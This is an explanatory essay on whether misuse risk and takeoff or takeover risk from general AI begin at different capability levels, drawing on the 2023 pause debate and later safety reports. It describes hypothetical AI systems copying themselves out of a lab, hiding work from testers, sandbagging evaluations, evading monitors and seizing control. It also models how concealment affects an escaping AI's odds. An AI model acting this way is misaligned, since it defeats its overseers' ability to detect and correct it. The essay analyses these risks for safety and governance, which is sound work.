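# Can misuse risk and takeoff risk from general AI systems be separated by capability level?

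## The claim, the reply and what turned on them

General AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess engine. People who study their risks worry mostly about two sorts of catastrophe. Someone might use such a system to do enormous harm, for instance by getting its help to make a biological weapon. Or AI might take over the research that improves AI, so that capability grows faster than anyone can supervise and people lose control of it. Researchers disagree about whether these dangers begin at the same level of capability. Some hold that a general system strong enough to help with a mass killing is already strong enough to set off the runaway process. Others expect misuse to become possible earlier, because an AI system working for a malicious person does not have to conceal its actions from that person and can leave the physical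 work to them. If they are right, there may be a period when misuse is a serious danger but a runaway is not yet possible, which governments and companies could use to prepare.

### The terms

Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It ranges from spam to nerve agents, but the argument is about serious misuse, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system can cause harm even if nobody wants it to, although a terrorist's AI system could also be misaligned.

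Takeoff is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Takeover is AI systems gaining power that people cannot take back. A takeoff may lead to a takeover, and writers often switch from one word to the other, but either could happen alone. For example, AI systems might multiply a company's rate of progress while doing exactly what it asks, and AI systems that run banks, factories and armies might become impossible to remove without having sped up AI research.

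A system's capability level is how much it can do, and its propensity is how inclined it is to do it. A model that can write working attack code but refuses every request for it has the capability without the propensity. Misuse requires only a capable system and a user who can get past its refusals, because the user supplies the intent, whereas a catastrophe from misalignment requires the system to have both the capability and the propensity. Two people can therefore agree about how capable a model is and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

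### The pause debate of 2023

In March 2023 some 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. That September the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, hosted the *AI Pause Debate* (2023), a series of posts on the costs and benefits of slowing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He reported that nobody would defend the letter's six-month pause and that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant.

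David Manheim, one of the participants, wanted a pause to last until regulators were ready. He envisioned an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small models and examine the largest new ones for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. He called for a multilateral agreement between countries and international corporations, and Bensinger (2023) supported this call in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) goes further, describing a halt that would cover new chips for large training runs and new algorithms as well as larger models, and that might last, with interruptions, for decades.

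"Aim for conditional pauses", posted on 25 September by an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory, proposed a different approach. Under a conditional pause, regulators would require a developer to stop improving its models once one reached a set level on standard tests. The developer could resume only after showing that the risk would not arise. The researcher's example used twelve tasks from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, for judging whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without help. Passing ten would trigger the pause. The researcher thought even this trigger was too easy to meet and would have argued for a harder test.

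The alternative was a ban on all models above a set size, measured by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The usual proposal set the limit at the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The researcher cited estimates by Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year and better hardware cut the price of compute by a further factor of 1.32. Together these make a given capability about 3.3 times cheaper each year, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability at the same level.

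The researcher argued for waiting for a test result because safety research goes better with powerful models to study, and because society would learn to handle misuse by watching what people did with deployed systems. Evidence of danger would also accumulate and make people more willing to pause for longer. More people would support the rule, since most can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a rule that takes effect later doesn't require any company to give up what it is already doing. The researcher granted that a ban by size is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to stop development too late, but thought a well-chosen trigger could make that last risk tiny.

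One version of the conditional pause needed no government. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how the leading developers could stop together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. With or without government, a conditional pause works only if the tests that trigger it detect danger while there is still time to act. The debate about regulation therefore came to depend on whether misuse risk and takeoff risk begin at the same capability level.

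### The exchange

The researcher's post ended with short responses to the other contributors. The researcher thought Manheim was arguing, in "What's in a Pause?" and "How could a moratorium fail?", that much of the risk from misaligned AI lay in the near future, so an unconditional pause should start immediately. The researcher doubted the premise, depending on what "near future" meant, and insisted that evaluators should judge a model's safety after training, not before.

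A commenter replied under the post. This was almost certainly Manheim, because the commenter answers the researcher's remarks as whoever wrote those two posts would, and refers to a pause starting in two years as "what I proposed". The commenter wrote that existential risks from AI come in many kinds, that uncontrolled takeoff was "only one longer term concern", and that misuse was nearer and more critical for immediate action. The commenter also argued that governments had to start now whichever risk came first, because climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and nuclear arms talks take years to begin and three or four more to finish.

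The researcher agreed that misuse might be only a few years off, and was even more puzzled by the call for an unconditional ban as a result. The researcher argued that it is much easier to tell whether people could misuse a system than whether it is misaligned, and asked why not ban only the systems that pose great misuse risks.

The commenter claimed that nobody could make a general AI system powerful enough for misuse that was not also powerful enough to pose risks of "essentially full takeoff", and called misuse risk and general capability "exactly the same thing". For the reasoning, the commenter pointed to an earlier discussion "in terms of autonomy", apparently the essay *What is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk from*, which treats the line between misuse and autonomous action as blurred. The commenter added that the practical disagreement was a strategic detail about whether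 the world needed a blanket ban on very large models until an international system could ban only the dangerous ones.

The researcher replied that the two kinds of danger differ hugely, even setting aside whether models will be misaligned at all. A misused AI does not have to hide its bad actions and can reason openly, step by step, about how to cause harm. It also gets active help from people. For example, a model might be very good at designing biological weapons but need a human to have the designs synthesized and released. On this view, a misaligned system acting alone needs abilities that a misused one does not. The researcher acknowledged that the abilities to act covertly and without human help might arrive together with the capability for misuse, "but I doubt that will happen".

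The researcher also accused the commenter of inconsistency. The commenter had just described misuse as the nearer risk and takeoff as the more distant one, but was now saying that no general system could pose one without the other.

The commenter's next reply returned to the ban without addressing the charge or the two differences. The commenter argued that nobody could write down a clear criterion for too high a risk of doom, because any criterion involves value judgements and nobody knows how capabilities arise. Until a regulator existed, the commenter said, there had to be a cutoff past which everything was forbidden, and the commenter wondered whether that really differed from a conditional ban. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself a criterion, and a worse one than a test of ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just committed to a conditional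 pause, an early form of the capability thresholds that several developers' policies now contain.

The commenter and the researcher were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The commenter had said that a conditional version of the two-year plan "seems fine", and the researcher wanted to start pushing for a conditional pause immediately because it would take time to set up. Each wrote only a few sentences on the factual question of whether the two risks can be separated.

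### Takeoff, takeover and misalignment

Some of the disagreement comes from the words. The commenter spoke of takeoff, but the researcher's reply, which refers to "misalignment threat models", is about takeover by a misaligned system. The two advantages it lists, not needing to hide and having help from people, are advantages over a system that is trying to take power or escape control. Such a system must hide its plans from its overseers and find a way to get physical work done.

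A takeoff could also happen openly and with human help. Suppose a company sets its models to work on designing better models. The company wants the research done and supplies the computers and electricity, so the AI has nothing to hide and gets as much human help as it can use. Both conditions that the researcher attributed to misuse would hold here too. The reply therefore leaves open whether serious misuse needs less capability than a takeoff of this kind. It is much more relevant to what might happen afterwards, if the resulting systems turned out to have aims of their own.

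The claim is ambiguous in a similar way. "Powerful enough to be used for misuse" leaves the scale of misuse open, and people can misuse quite weak systems, so the claim is plausible only for serious misuse. The commenter's phrase "uncontrolled AI takeoff" also combines fast progress with a loss of control. A system might be able to accelerate AI research without being able to defeat the people who run it, in which case the claim would be true of takeoff but not of takeover.

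The researcher's remark that misuse is easier to test for does not show that evaluators would find the capability to drive a takeoff any harder to measure than the capability for misuse. Whether people could misuse a model depends mostly on its capability level, and whether it could drive a takeoff is also a matter of capability. Whether a model is misaligned depends instead on its aims, which come under propensity and which a clever system might disguise.

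### Separated by level, by time or by test

"Separated" also has more than one meaning, and an answer to the question in one sense does not settle it in the others.

A risk's threshold is the capability level at which it becomes serious. Misuse risk and takeoff risk can be separated by level if some general systems lie above the threshold for serious misuse and below the threshold for takeoff. The commenter said that nobody could build such a system, which is a strong claim, since a single clear example would refute it. The researcher defended the weaker claim that the thresholds probably differ. Participants in the pause debate also discussed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that can propose toxic molecules. Nobody supposes that such a program could start a takeoff, but it is a narrow tool, so it isn't a counterexample to a claim about general systems. The order of the thresholds could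 in principle be reversed, since a model trained on software and mathematics but not on biology might speed up AI research while being useless to a bioterrorist.

The risks are separate in time only if the interval between the two thresholds is long enough to act in, and how long that is depends on the action: a company can withdraw a model in a day, while the commenter's treaties take years. The same gap in capability can take a short or long time to cross, depending on the pace of progress. Another commenter under the post gave a 70 per cent probability to a rather small value for what the researcher Tom Davidson calls the FLOP gap, roughly the extra training compute that separates AI able to do a fifth of human cognitive work from AI able to do all of it. The commenter's range was 0.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3 to 300 times as much compute. At the 3.3-fold yearly gain that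 the first post quoted, a developer with a fixed budget would need between one and five years to cross the gap. A developer that spent ten times as much on its next model would save two of those years. AI may shorten the interval further by speeding up the work. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because each new model helps to build its successor, the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities goes faster than the fifth before it. The higher regulators set the trigger for a pause, the less time they would therefore have to act.

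The commenter could also have answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that the same systems will be capable of both misuse and takeoff, but that misuse will do its damage sooner, because a malicious user can begin on the day of release while a takeoff takes months or years to build up. The commenter did not offer this defence, which would require accepting that no system will be dangerous only through misuse.

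Lastly, the risks are separate by test if an evaluation can tell which side of each threshold a model is on. The conditional pause depends on this. Leaving aside companies that ignore the rules, the researcher saw two ways the pause could fail. A model might copy itself out of the developer's control during training or testing, or it might sandbag, deliberately doing badly on the tests. The researcher thought both were harder than anything a human could manage in the model's position, and called the chance of meeting a model capable of either before one that passed ten of the twelve ARC Evals tasks "negligible". To keep evaluators from missing a model's abilities, the researcher suggested having at least three auditors examine each model and paying them according to how much performance they drew out of it.

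The commenter who expected a small FLOP gap worried instead that a test might work perfectly and still come too late. If takeoff was close enough to the trigger, another laboratory, or hobbyists improving an older model, could reach it during the pause. Regulators could set the trigger lower, but nobody knew how much lower, and the commenter asked whether a proper margin would mean that the tests should have triggered a pause already.

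## Arguments that the two risks cannot be separated

The commenter in the 2023 exchange claimed that nobody could build a general system capable enough for misuse but not for takeoff, and gave hardly any reasons. Five arguments from other discussions of AI risk might support this claim. Each would have to show that serious misuse requires as much capability as takeoff, or at least as much as takeover. Showing that the dangers are similar or tend to occur together is not enough.

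### Autonomy as a matter of degree

In the essay on autonomy that the commenter pointed to, Manheim objects to sorting AI systems into tools, which people may misuse, and agents, which have their own goals and pose the "real" risk. He argues that autonomy comes in degrees, with no point at which a system stops being somebody's tool. If misuse is the danger from tools and takeover is the danger from agents, then no sharp line divides the two dangers either. He supports his claim about autonomy with four stories set in 2028, five years after he wrote the essay.

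In one scenario, a financial firm adapts an open-source language model to trade on the market. Three earlier attempts failed, each with a million dollars for computing and another million in funding, although the last stayed solvent for almost a month. The new system can use only the money allotted to it, but it has unrestricted access to the market. It also has access to much of the firm's own data, because the firm cares more about training data than security. It makes a moderate profit, partly by trading ahead of customers' orders and mining private conversations for inside information. The staff who review its trades aren't really looking for misbehaviour, and nobody discovers what it is doing.

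This case is not misuse, because nobody at the firm set out to harm anyone. Manheim thinks the firm was negligent but probably not criminal. The case isn't clearly misalignment either, since the firm wanted a profit and only the means were unintended.

In another story, a terrorist group or rogue state wants to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner. The group gives the job to an agent built on a language model and tells it to keep the project secret and present a plan before carrying it out. The agent settles on kidnapping an official but cannot tell whether this will work, so it rehearses on a random stranger. It hires a cab company, forges emails to lure the victim, and tells the contractors they are helping with a surprise birthday party. The group then rejects the plan as too risky, shuts down the machine and erases the logs, unaware that the victim is locked in a rented room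 without food or water. Manheim calls this an accident during misuse. It is misuse because the group deliberately used an AI system to do harm, but nobody in the group chose the harm that resulted.

The remaining stories are about systems that escape human control. In one, testers at an AI laboratory ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model imitates descriptions of such attempts in its training data, hiding its work from the testers and trying to copy itself to an insecure network, perhaps through a drive that someone will later plug into a connected machine. No one notices an extra terabyte of files, and the testers report that the attempt failed. Days later the copy gets out and works out what an autonomous AI would do. Because people widely regard such systems as unwise and most countries ban them, it concludes that it must be malevolent. It starts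 hiding, gathering resources and planning for its own survival.

Elsewhere, a company that hopes to create a sentient machine tells its system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. The system soon earns enough to cover its costs. With its makers' approval, it builds models to supervise itself. It consults the makers less and less, while they collect large dividends and keep quiet. Within months, it controls almost all the capital on earth through corporate takeovers.

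Only the kidnapping is misuse in the sense of deliberate harm, because the testers were trying to prevent harm and the company thought it was doing something wonderful. Manheim concludes that nothing in the stories goes beyond the misuse and carelessness that people should expect, but he counts "accidental" misuse as well as deliberate misuse. This broader definition of misuse causes much of the blurring between the two risks.

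Even if autonomy is a continuum, the thresholds for misuse and takeover could lie far apart on it, just as wax and iron melt at very different temperatures. In Manheim's stories, the one case of misuse requires much less ability than the clearest case of takeover. Rehearsing a kidnapping takes some forged emails, a few bookings and a disabled phone. Acquiring the world's capital means outmanoeuvring every bank, company and government, even if, as Manheim describes it, the system is only faster and better coordinated than people. The kidnapping also has a single victim, which puts it well below serious misuse, so the stories don't show how capable a system must be to help with a mass killing. They don't describe a takeoff either. The nearest thing to one is an order for new chips that happen to suit the self-directed system.

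The stories are more informative about propensity. A takeover may start because somebody tells a system to become autonomous, whether for a safety test or out of ambition, and not because the system develops hostile aims by itself, as people often picture. If many people have access to systems capable of acting on that instruction, somebody would probably give it.

### After the first instruction

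In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he offered as a provocation, Richard Ngo argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He started from the prospect of AI systems turning from tools into agents. A person who wants to misuse an agent will give it an instruction, and the agent will then plan and act autonomously. A misaligned agent would behave in much the same way without the instruction. The two processes would look identical in many respects "except for the very first bit", and Ngo doubted that this initial difference was a good basis for dividing up threats.

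He argues partly on technical grounds that defences against misuse and misalignment overlap. A company needs much of the same machinery to monitor what users ask of its models and what the models do. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour, is a similar problem to finding a model that behaves well until some circumstance makes it switch to a different policy. Jailbreaking, in which a person finds an input that gets a model to misbehave, resembles one AI system passing another a covert message with the same effect.

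The rest of his case is about governance, where he thinks the scale of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. If the worry is terrorists making biological weapons, it seems wise not to release powerful models openly. But military programmes are probably responsible for most of the worst biological weapons. States will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases it, and open models might be more useful for defending against them than for attacking. A misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo therefore proposes thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. They range from terrorist groups to law-breaking corporations and beyond, and he thinks most technical and political work against them can proceed without settling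 whether humans or AIs are in charge.

None of this directly shows how much capability each danger requires. Burgling a house and robbing a central bank are similar crimes, and similar locks and alarms may hinder both, but robbing the bank takes far more skill. Ngo did not claim that the thresholds were equal. The commenter's conclusion follows from Ngo's argument only if any agent able to carry out a seriously harmful instruction could also carry out a takeover, which is the point in dispute.

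Thinking in terms of coalitions even makes it easier to see how the thresholds could differ, because what a coalition can do depends on the combined abilities of its human and AI members. If the humans bring money, a laboratory and scientific training, the AI has to supply only what they lack. The less they bring, the more capable the AI must be, and an AI acting alone has to supply everything. The definition also fits some misuse poorly. Ngo counts terrorist groups among his coalitions, but a group that wanted only to kill people would not be trying to grab power, and it might need much less from an AI than a group seeking power would.

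The similarity between the two risks is still useful to someone designing safeguards. A single monitoring system might protect against both, which makes it less urgent to know which will come first. But the similarity does not help a regulator choose the capability level at which to require that system.

### Takeover on request

A person who can tell an agent to do almost anything can tell it to take over. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, includes this possibility among three kinds of loss of control. People may lose control passively, by leaving decisions to systems they no longer check. A misaligned system may actively undermine their control. Or a system may undermine it because somebody designed or instructed it to.

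If safeguards were lacking, a single person might be able to make a capable enough AI system resist interference and ignore all later requests by instructing it to do so. The report's possible motives for this include a wish to cause harm, a wish to protect an AI system from outside interference, and the view, held by some AI researchers, that humanity should give way to superior machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may try to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. It is very uncertain how many people have any of these motives.

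*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats loss of control that a person intends as misuse. Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would reduce them, and they expect stopping someone from ordering a takeover to have more in common with stopping terrorists from using AI to develop weapons than with preventing a misaligned system from acting on its own. A developer can counter a human adversary by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, restricting access to vetted users and protecting the model from theft. If the AI itself is the adversary, the developer has to give it the right aims in training and limit the damage it could do if that fails. Shah and colleagues accept that a single incident can call for both kinds of measure, for example if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to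 help it escape.

This way of classifying the risk suggests a short argument:

1. Any system that could take over for reasons of its own could also take over because someone told it to.
2. Using a system to take over is serious misuse.
3. So any system capable of takeover is capable of serious misuse.

The argument is nearly sound, provided that the system does what it is told, but it doesn't establish the commenter's claim. Let *M* be the lowest capability level at which serious misuse is possible and *T* the lowest level at which takeover is possible. The argument shows that *M* is no higher than *T*, but the commenter's claim requires *M* to be no lower than *T*. Serious misuse could still become possible before takeover, or both could become possible at the same level, so the researcher who opposed the commenter could accept the argument without changing position.

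This argument applies less well to takeoff. A user could tell a system to improve itself, but the system would need the computing power of a leading developer to do so, and hardly any users have that. A model might therefore be able to drive a takeoff inside the company that made it without being much use to malicious customers.

*T* is not fixed either. The 2025 report notes that the capabilities needed to undermine control depend on a system's tools and the safeguards around it, and that the minimum will rise if oversight improves. The 2026 edition describes three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity. Researchers now study propensity separately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this work as finding out how often and why systems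 use the capabilities that undermine control. Someone who orders a takeover supplies the propensity and may also supply the opportunity, by giving the system access to computers and bank accounts or by turning off the monitoring. An intended takeover should therefore require less capability than one that a system attempts against everyone's wishes.

A better reason to think that *M* and *T* are close is that misuse and takeover draw on some of the same skills. The 2025 report lists ten capabilities that might, in some combination, enable an AI system to undermine human control. They include offensive hacking, persuasion and general scientific research, all of which a malicious user would want. The Singapore document cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with frontier hacking abilities, as a current example, and calls for continuous study and monitoring of such systems in case they could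 power fully autonomous agents in cyberspace. But the 2025 list also includes evading oversight, self-copying and recognising tests, which matter much more to a system working against its overseers than to one helping a willing user. Experts have not agreed on which combination would be enough for a takeover, and Shah and colleagues decline to name one capability level at which all the risks they consider would emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. If the shared and unshared skills always improved together, *M* and *T* might coincide in practice, and correlations between benchmarks are some evidence on whether they do.

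### Control as a condition of misuse

An AI system capable of taking over is useful to a would-be dictator only if he can control it. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use this point to pose a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. A misaligned AGI might well disempower humanity, since power helps with almost any goal. An aligned AGI, one that tries to do what its designers or users want, would not seek power for goals of its own, but it would give the people who control it the means to disempower others. They argue that anyone who thinks a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also think that whoever controls an AGI could use it to overpower everyone else.

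Aligning a system to its users can raise the risk of misuse, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards those they prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which someone trying to make a weapon would also want. Developers train models to be harmless to counter this, but as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, users keep finding ways around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A model's designers can get around it more easily than users, because they can retrain the model or alter its internal representations directly. Their company's owners or government might also compel them to do so.

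Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this tradeoff varies with circumstances. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests would leave nobody outside the group it served. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough to make a takeover unlikely but not enough to be a dependable weapon, or the reverse. They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its users' current goals, from dynamic alignment, where its goals change with theirs. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover but, for the same reason, allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

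A sufficiently capable agent might successfully resist misuse. But many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, and a system that accepts correction from its developers may also accept redirection from someone with worse intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures, such as easing competition between developers, which could reduce both risks. They admit that their assessment of the techniques is speculative and covers only a few of them.

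The dilemma places misuse and takeover at the same capability level largely because of how it defines AGI. A system that surpasses humans at nearly everything can do whatever groups of very capable humans can do, including make biological weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant that the language models of 2025 may not have given many people access to such weapons, because most of those people would still lack laboratory skills and equipment. If there is a gap between the capability levels at which the two risks arise, it lies somewhere between those models and AGI, a range their argument does not cover. They do show that evaluators can't judge the overall danger from capability alone. At the level of AGI, evidence that a system faithfully follows its operators would ease concern about takeover but raise concern about misuse.

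### The largest and smallest misuse

A participant in a forum discussion of AI risk made a more modest version of the commenter's claim, arguing that misuse threatens human extinction only when AI is very powerful, and that by then AI acting for itself matters too. This participant thought it made no difference which danger was worse, because both needed attention and humanity would get no second attempt after a failure. The other person in the discussion had argued that the risks add up, so the technology could kill ordinary people whether or not it worked as designed, and had not meant to play down misalignment.

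Similar reasoning applies to a small group that wants to rule permanently. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides. Shah and colleagues observe that the more real-world actions a bad actor can automate, the less they need other people's help. To do without that help entirely, the group would need AI that could fight, watch the population and run the administration. Such AI would already hold the means of rule, so the group could do little if the AI stopped obeying. For this kind of misuse, *M* and *T* are very close. The group might even plan a takeoff, since the people best placed to seize permanent rule would be those who run an AI company or the government with authority over it, and they could use AI research to build a decisive lead.

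The premise is weaker when applied to extinction. A pathogen capable of killing everyone might come from a system that had extraordinary ability in biology but could not govern or fight, working with people who had a laboratory. Perhaps nobody can build such a system without giving it the other abilities too, but the participant needed to show this and gave no argument for it.

Another forum discussion divides misuse by who commits it. Weak actors may gain the ability to do enormous damage. This is most dangerous where AI helps attackers more than defenders. The usual example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design biological weapons beyond its own skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious effort to produce such weapons and failed. Already powerful actors may gain an advantage no one else can overcome. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within and keep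 the population under total surveillance, or the head of an AI company might try to become a dictator.

The division was meant to show that the usual safeguards address only half of the problem. Developers can train a model to refuse a terrorist's requests or leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data, but the people who run the company have authority over the model and don't need to steal it. More openness about what companies are doing, and security against insiders, would do more to restrain them. Someone replied that refusals could still hinder an executive, who would have to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the company could control access to that version.

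Weak and powerful actors also need different things from an AI system. A government already has scientists and laboratories, but it depends on the cooperation of many people, and only a system that can replace those people would end that dependence. A small group with a laboratory and willing members may lack only expertise. Aum Shinrikyo might have been able to carry out a mass killing if an AI system had told it what the group was doing wrong, and that system would not have needed the ability to run a country or deceive its developers. Large cyberattacks probably require a level of capability between these two. A criminal might need an agent that can break into many networks with little direction, and the same skills would help that agent escape from its developer.

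The claim that the risks are inseparable is therefore strongest for permanent seizures of power and weakest for attacks by small groups. Both count as serious misuse, so a general system that could help with such an attack but could not take over would be a counterexample. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* predicted roughly this kind of system, writing that AI short of AGI would be able to cause meaningful harm when used by people who wanted to cause it, well before AGI could cause such harm through misalignment. The participant reasoned that misalignment becomes a problem mainly when an AI system's solutions are too difficult for people to check. Instructions for making a weapon could be simple enough to check and still work.

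## Arguments that misuse needs less capability

The researcher in the 2023 exchange expected misuse to come first because an AI acting against everyone's wishes must conceal what it is doing and get physical work done without a willing partner. If doing both takes much more capability than causing the harm, some systems will be dangerous in the hands of malicious people before they are dangerous on their own.

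### Hiding and physical work

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first, and their developers can read that reasoning. A model plotting against its developer therefore has to plan in its internal calculations, which people can't easily follow, or disguise its written plans as something innocent. It also has to make its actions look like ordinary work and behave well whenever someone might be testing it. It has to keep this up until people can no longer stop it, and a single mistake might get it shut down.

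Some kinds of harm require more physical work than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares each harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder for reaching it. Expertise, money, materials, premises and staff are all rungs, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, regardless of how severe it would be.

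An AI acting alone starts without most of the skills and resources that people would bring. This hardly matters in hacking, because the whole operation takes place on computers, and CSIS describes AI agents that have already done much of the work by themselves. It matters a great deal in biology. In 2026 scientists used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project required expert researchers, specially adapted models, synthetic DNA and a lot of laboratory screening. About 19 in 20 of the designs they tested failed, which they could learn only by making them.

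CSIS concludes that such work gives little reason to expect rogue agents or malicious novices to manufacture biological weapons soon, though AI may add to what a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider can already do. Nuclear weapons are further out of reach, because an AI model can't supply enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or the authority of a state. The researcher's example, a biological weapon, suits the argument from human help well. For a large cyberattack, an AI would lose much less by acting without a human partner, so the argument has to depend mainly on concealment.

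### A plan as a chain of stages

A simple model shows how the two demands combine. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way to compare the danger thresholds that different AI companies use. For misuse they estimate expected harm, which is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success does. Many attacks proceed in stages and fail if any stage fails, so the chance of success is a product:

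*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to human attackers who use AI, but it works equally well for an AI acting alone. *P*(pair) is the chance that a person and an AI succeed at a plan together, and *P*(alone) is the chance that the AI succeeds at the same plan by itself. *P*(alone) includes an extra factor, *c*, the chance that the AI stays undetected long enough to finish.

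Suppose a plan has four stages, with numbers invented to show the arithmetic. The pair's chances of success at each stage are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.09. The AI alone has chances of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and it must also stay undetected, which has a chance of 0.2. Its overall chance of success is about 0.0011, so the pair is about 83 times as likely to succeed.

The AI may also be able to recruit people, in which case it passes a stage if either it or its recruits succeed. Anterola and colleagues use a formula for a similar case, in which a hacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and fails only if both methods fail. If the AI's own chance of passing a stage is *a*, and its recruits succeed 20 per cent of the time, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − 0.2). This raises the chances of passing the last three stages to 0.44,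 0.28 and 0.36.

| Who carries out the plan | Chances at the four stages | *c* | Chance of success | Pair's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | none | 0.09 | |
| AI alone | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0011 | 83 times |
| AI alone, with no risk of detection | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | 0.0054 | 17 times |
| AI with recruits | 0.9, 0.44, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.0080 | 11 times |
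| AI with recruits, with no risk of detection | 0.9, 0.44, 0.28, 0.36 | 1 | 0.040 | 2.3 times |

In this example, lacking human help makes the AI about 17 times less likely to succeed, and having to hide makes it another 5 times less likely. If the AI recruits people, the first factor falls from 17 to 2.3, and hiding becomes the larger handicap. The ratios depend on the numbers assumed, but a person working with the AI should usually be more likely to succeed than the AI alone, because the person can let the AI handle any stage it does better. The exceptions are cases where the person gets in the way, or where the AI refuses to help or holds back.

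The ratio of 83 compares two chances of success at one capability level, so it doesn't measure the interval between the thresholds, which is a distance between two levels. That interval depends on how much more capable the AI would have to become to match, by itself, the pair's current 0.09. Tripling *c* and each of the AI's last three chances would raise *c* to 0.6 and give stage chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, for an overall chance of about 0.087. If one new generation of models brought that improvement, the interval would last for one generation. Gains at several stages multiply, so an AI's chance of success could go from negligible to serious quite suddenly. But a single stage that stays close to zero keeps the overall chance low, however good the AI becomes at the rest, and in biology the physical work may be such a stage.

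The formula can also mislead if people estimate the stages separately. It is exact only when the chance given for each stage assumes success at the earlier ones, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates neglect correlation between stages and don't vary with the type of attacker. Suppose that half of all groups have a 0.8 chance at each of two stages, and the other half have 0.2. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25 per cent. The true rate is 34 per cent, because the groups that pass the first stage are mostly the ones that will pass the second. Similarly, if an AI is likely to be either good at every stage or bad at every stage, multiplying middling estimates understates the danger from it. This matters to the dispute because the commenter in effect claims that all the relevant abilities arrive together.

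The number of attempts matters too. If ten groups each have an independent 0.09 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61 per cent. The AI alone would need about 87 attempts to match a single attempt by the pair. A failed attempt would alert the people who run it, so it might not get a second one unless it already had a copy running somewhere they couldn't reach.

### Misusers have to hide too

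The researcher's claim that a misused AI doesn't have to hide is true only about hiding from its user. Someone who uses a company's model to plan an attack has to hide this from the police and from the company, which can read the conversation. *P*(pair) therefore also needs a factor for the chance of avoiding detection, which could be small.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), a post written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses how to stop a few people who want to make a biological weapon but aren't leading experts. Greenblatt assumes that they need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or possibly thousands of queries to a model. He would have the developer leave the relevant biology out of its main model and offer it through a separate, more expensive service, open only to customers who had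 proved their identity. Several AI monitors would check the traffic, and human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would permanently ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

Monitors of this kind can miss nearly every dangerous query and still catch the group. Greenblatt supposes that they catch each query only 5 per cent of the time and that the plan takes 100 queries. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the company catches the group 99.4 per cent of the time. In the invented example, this would reduce the pair's chance from 0.09 to about 0.0005, roughly half the chance of the AI acting alone. This would reverse the order of the two risks without any change in the model's capability.

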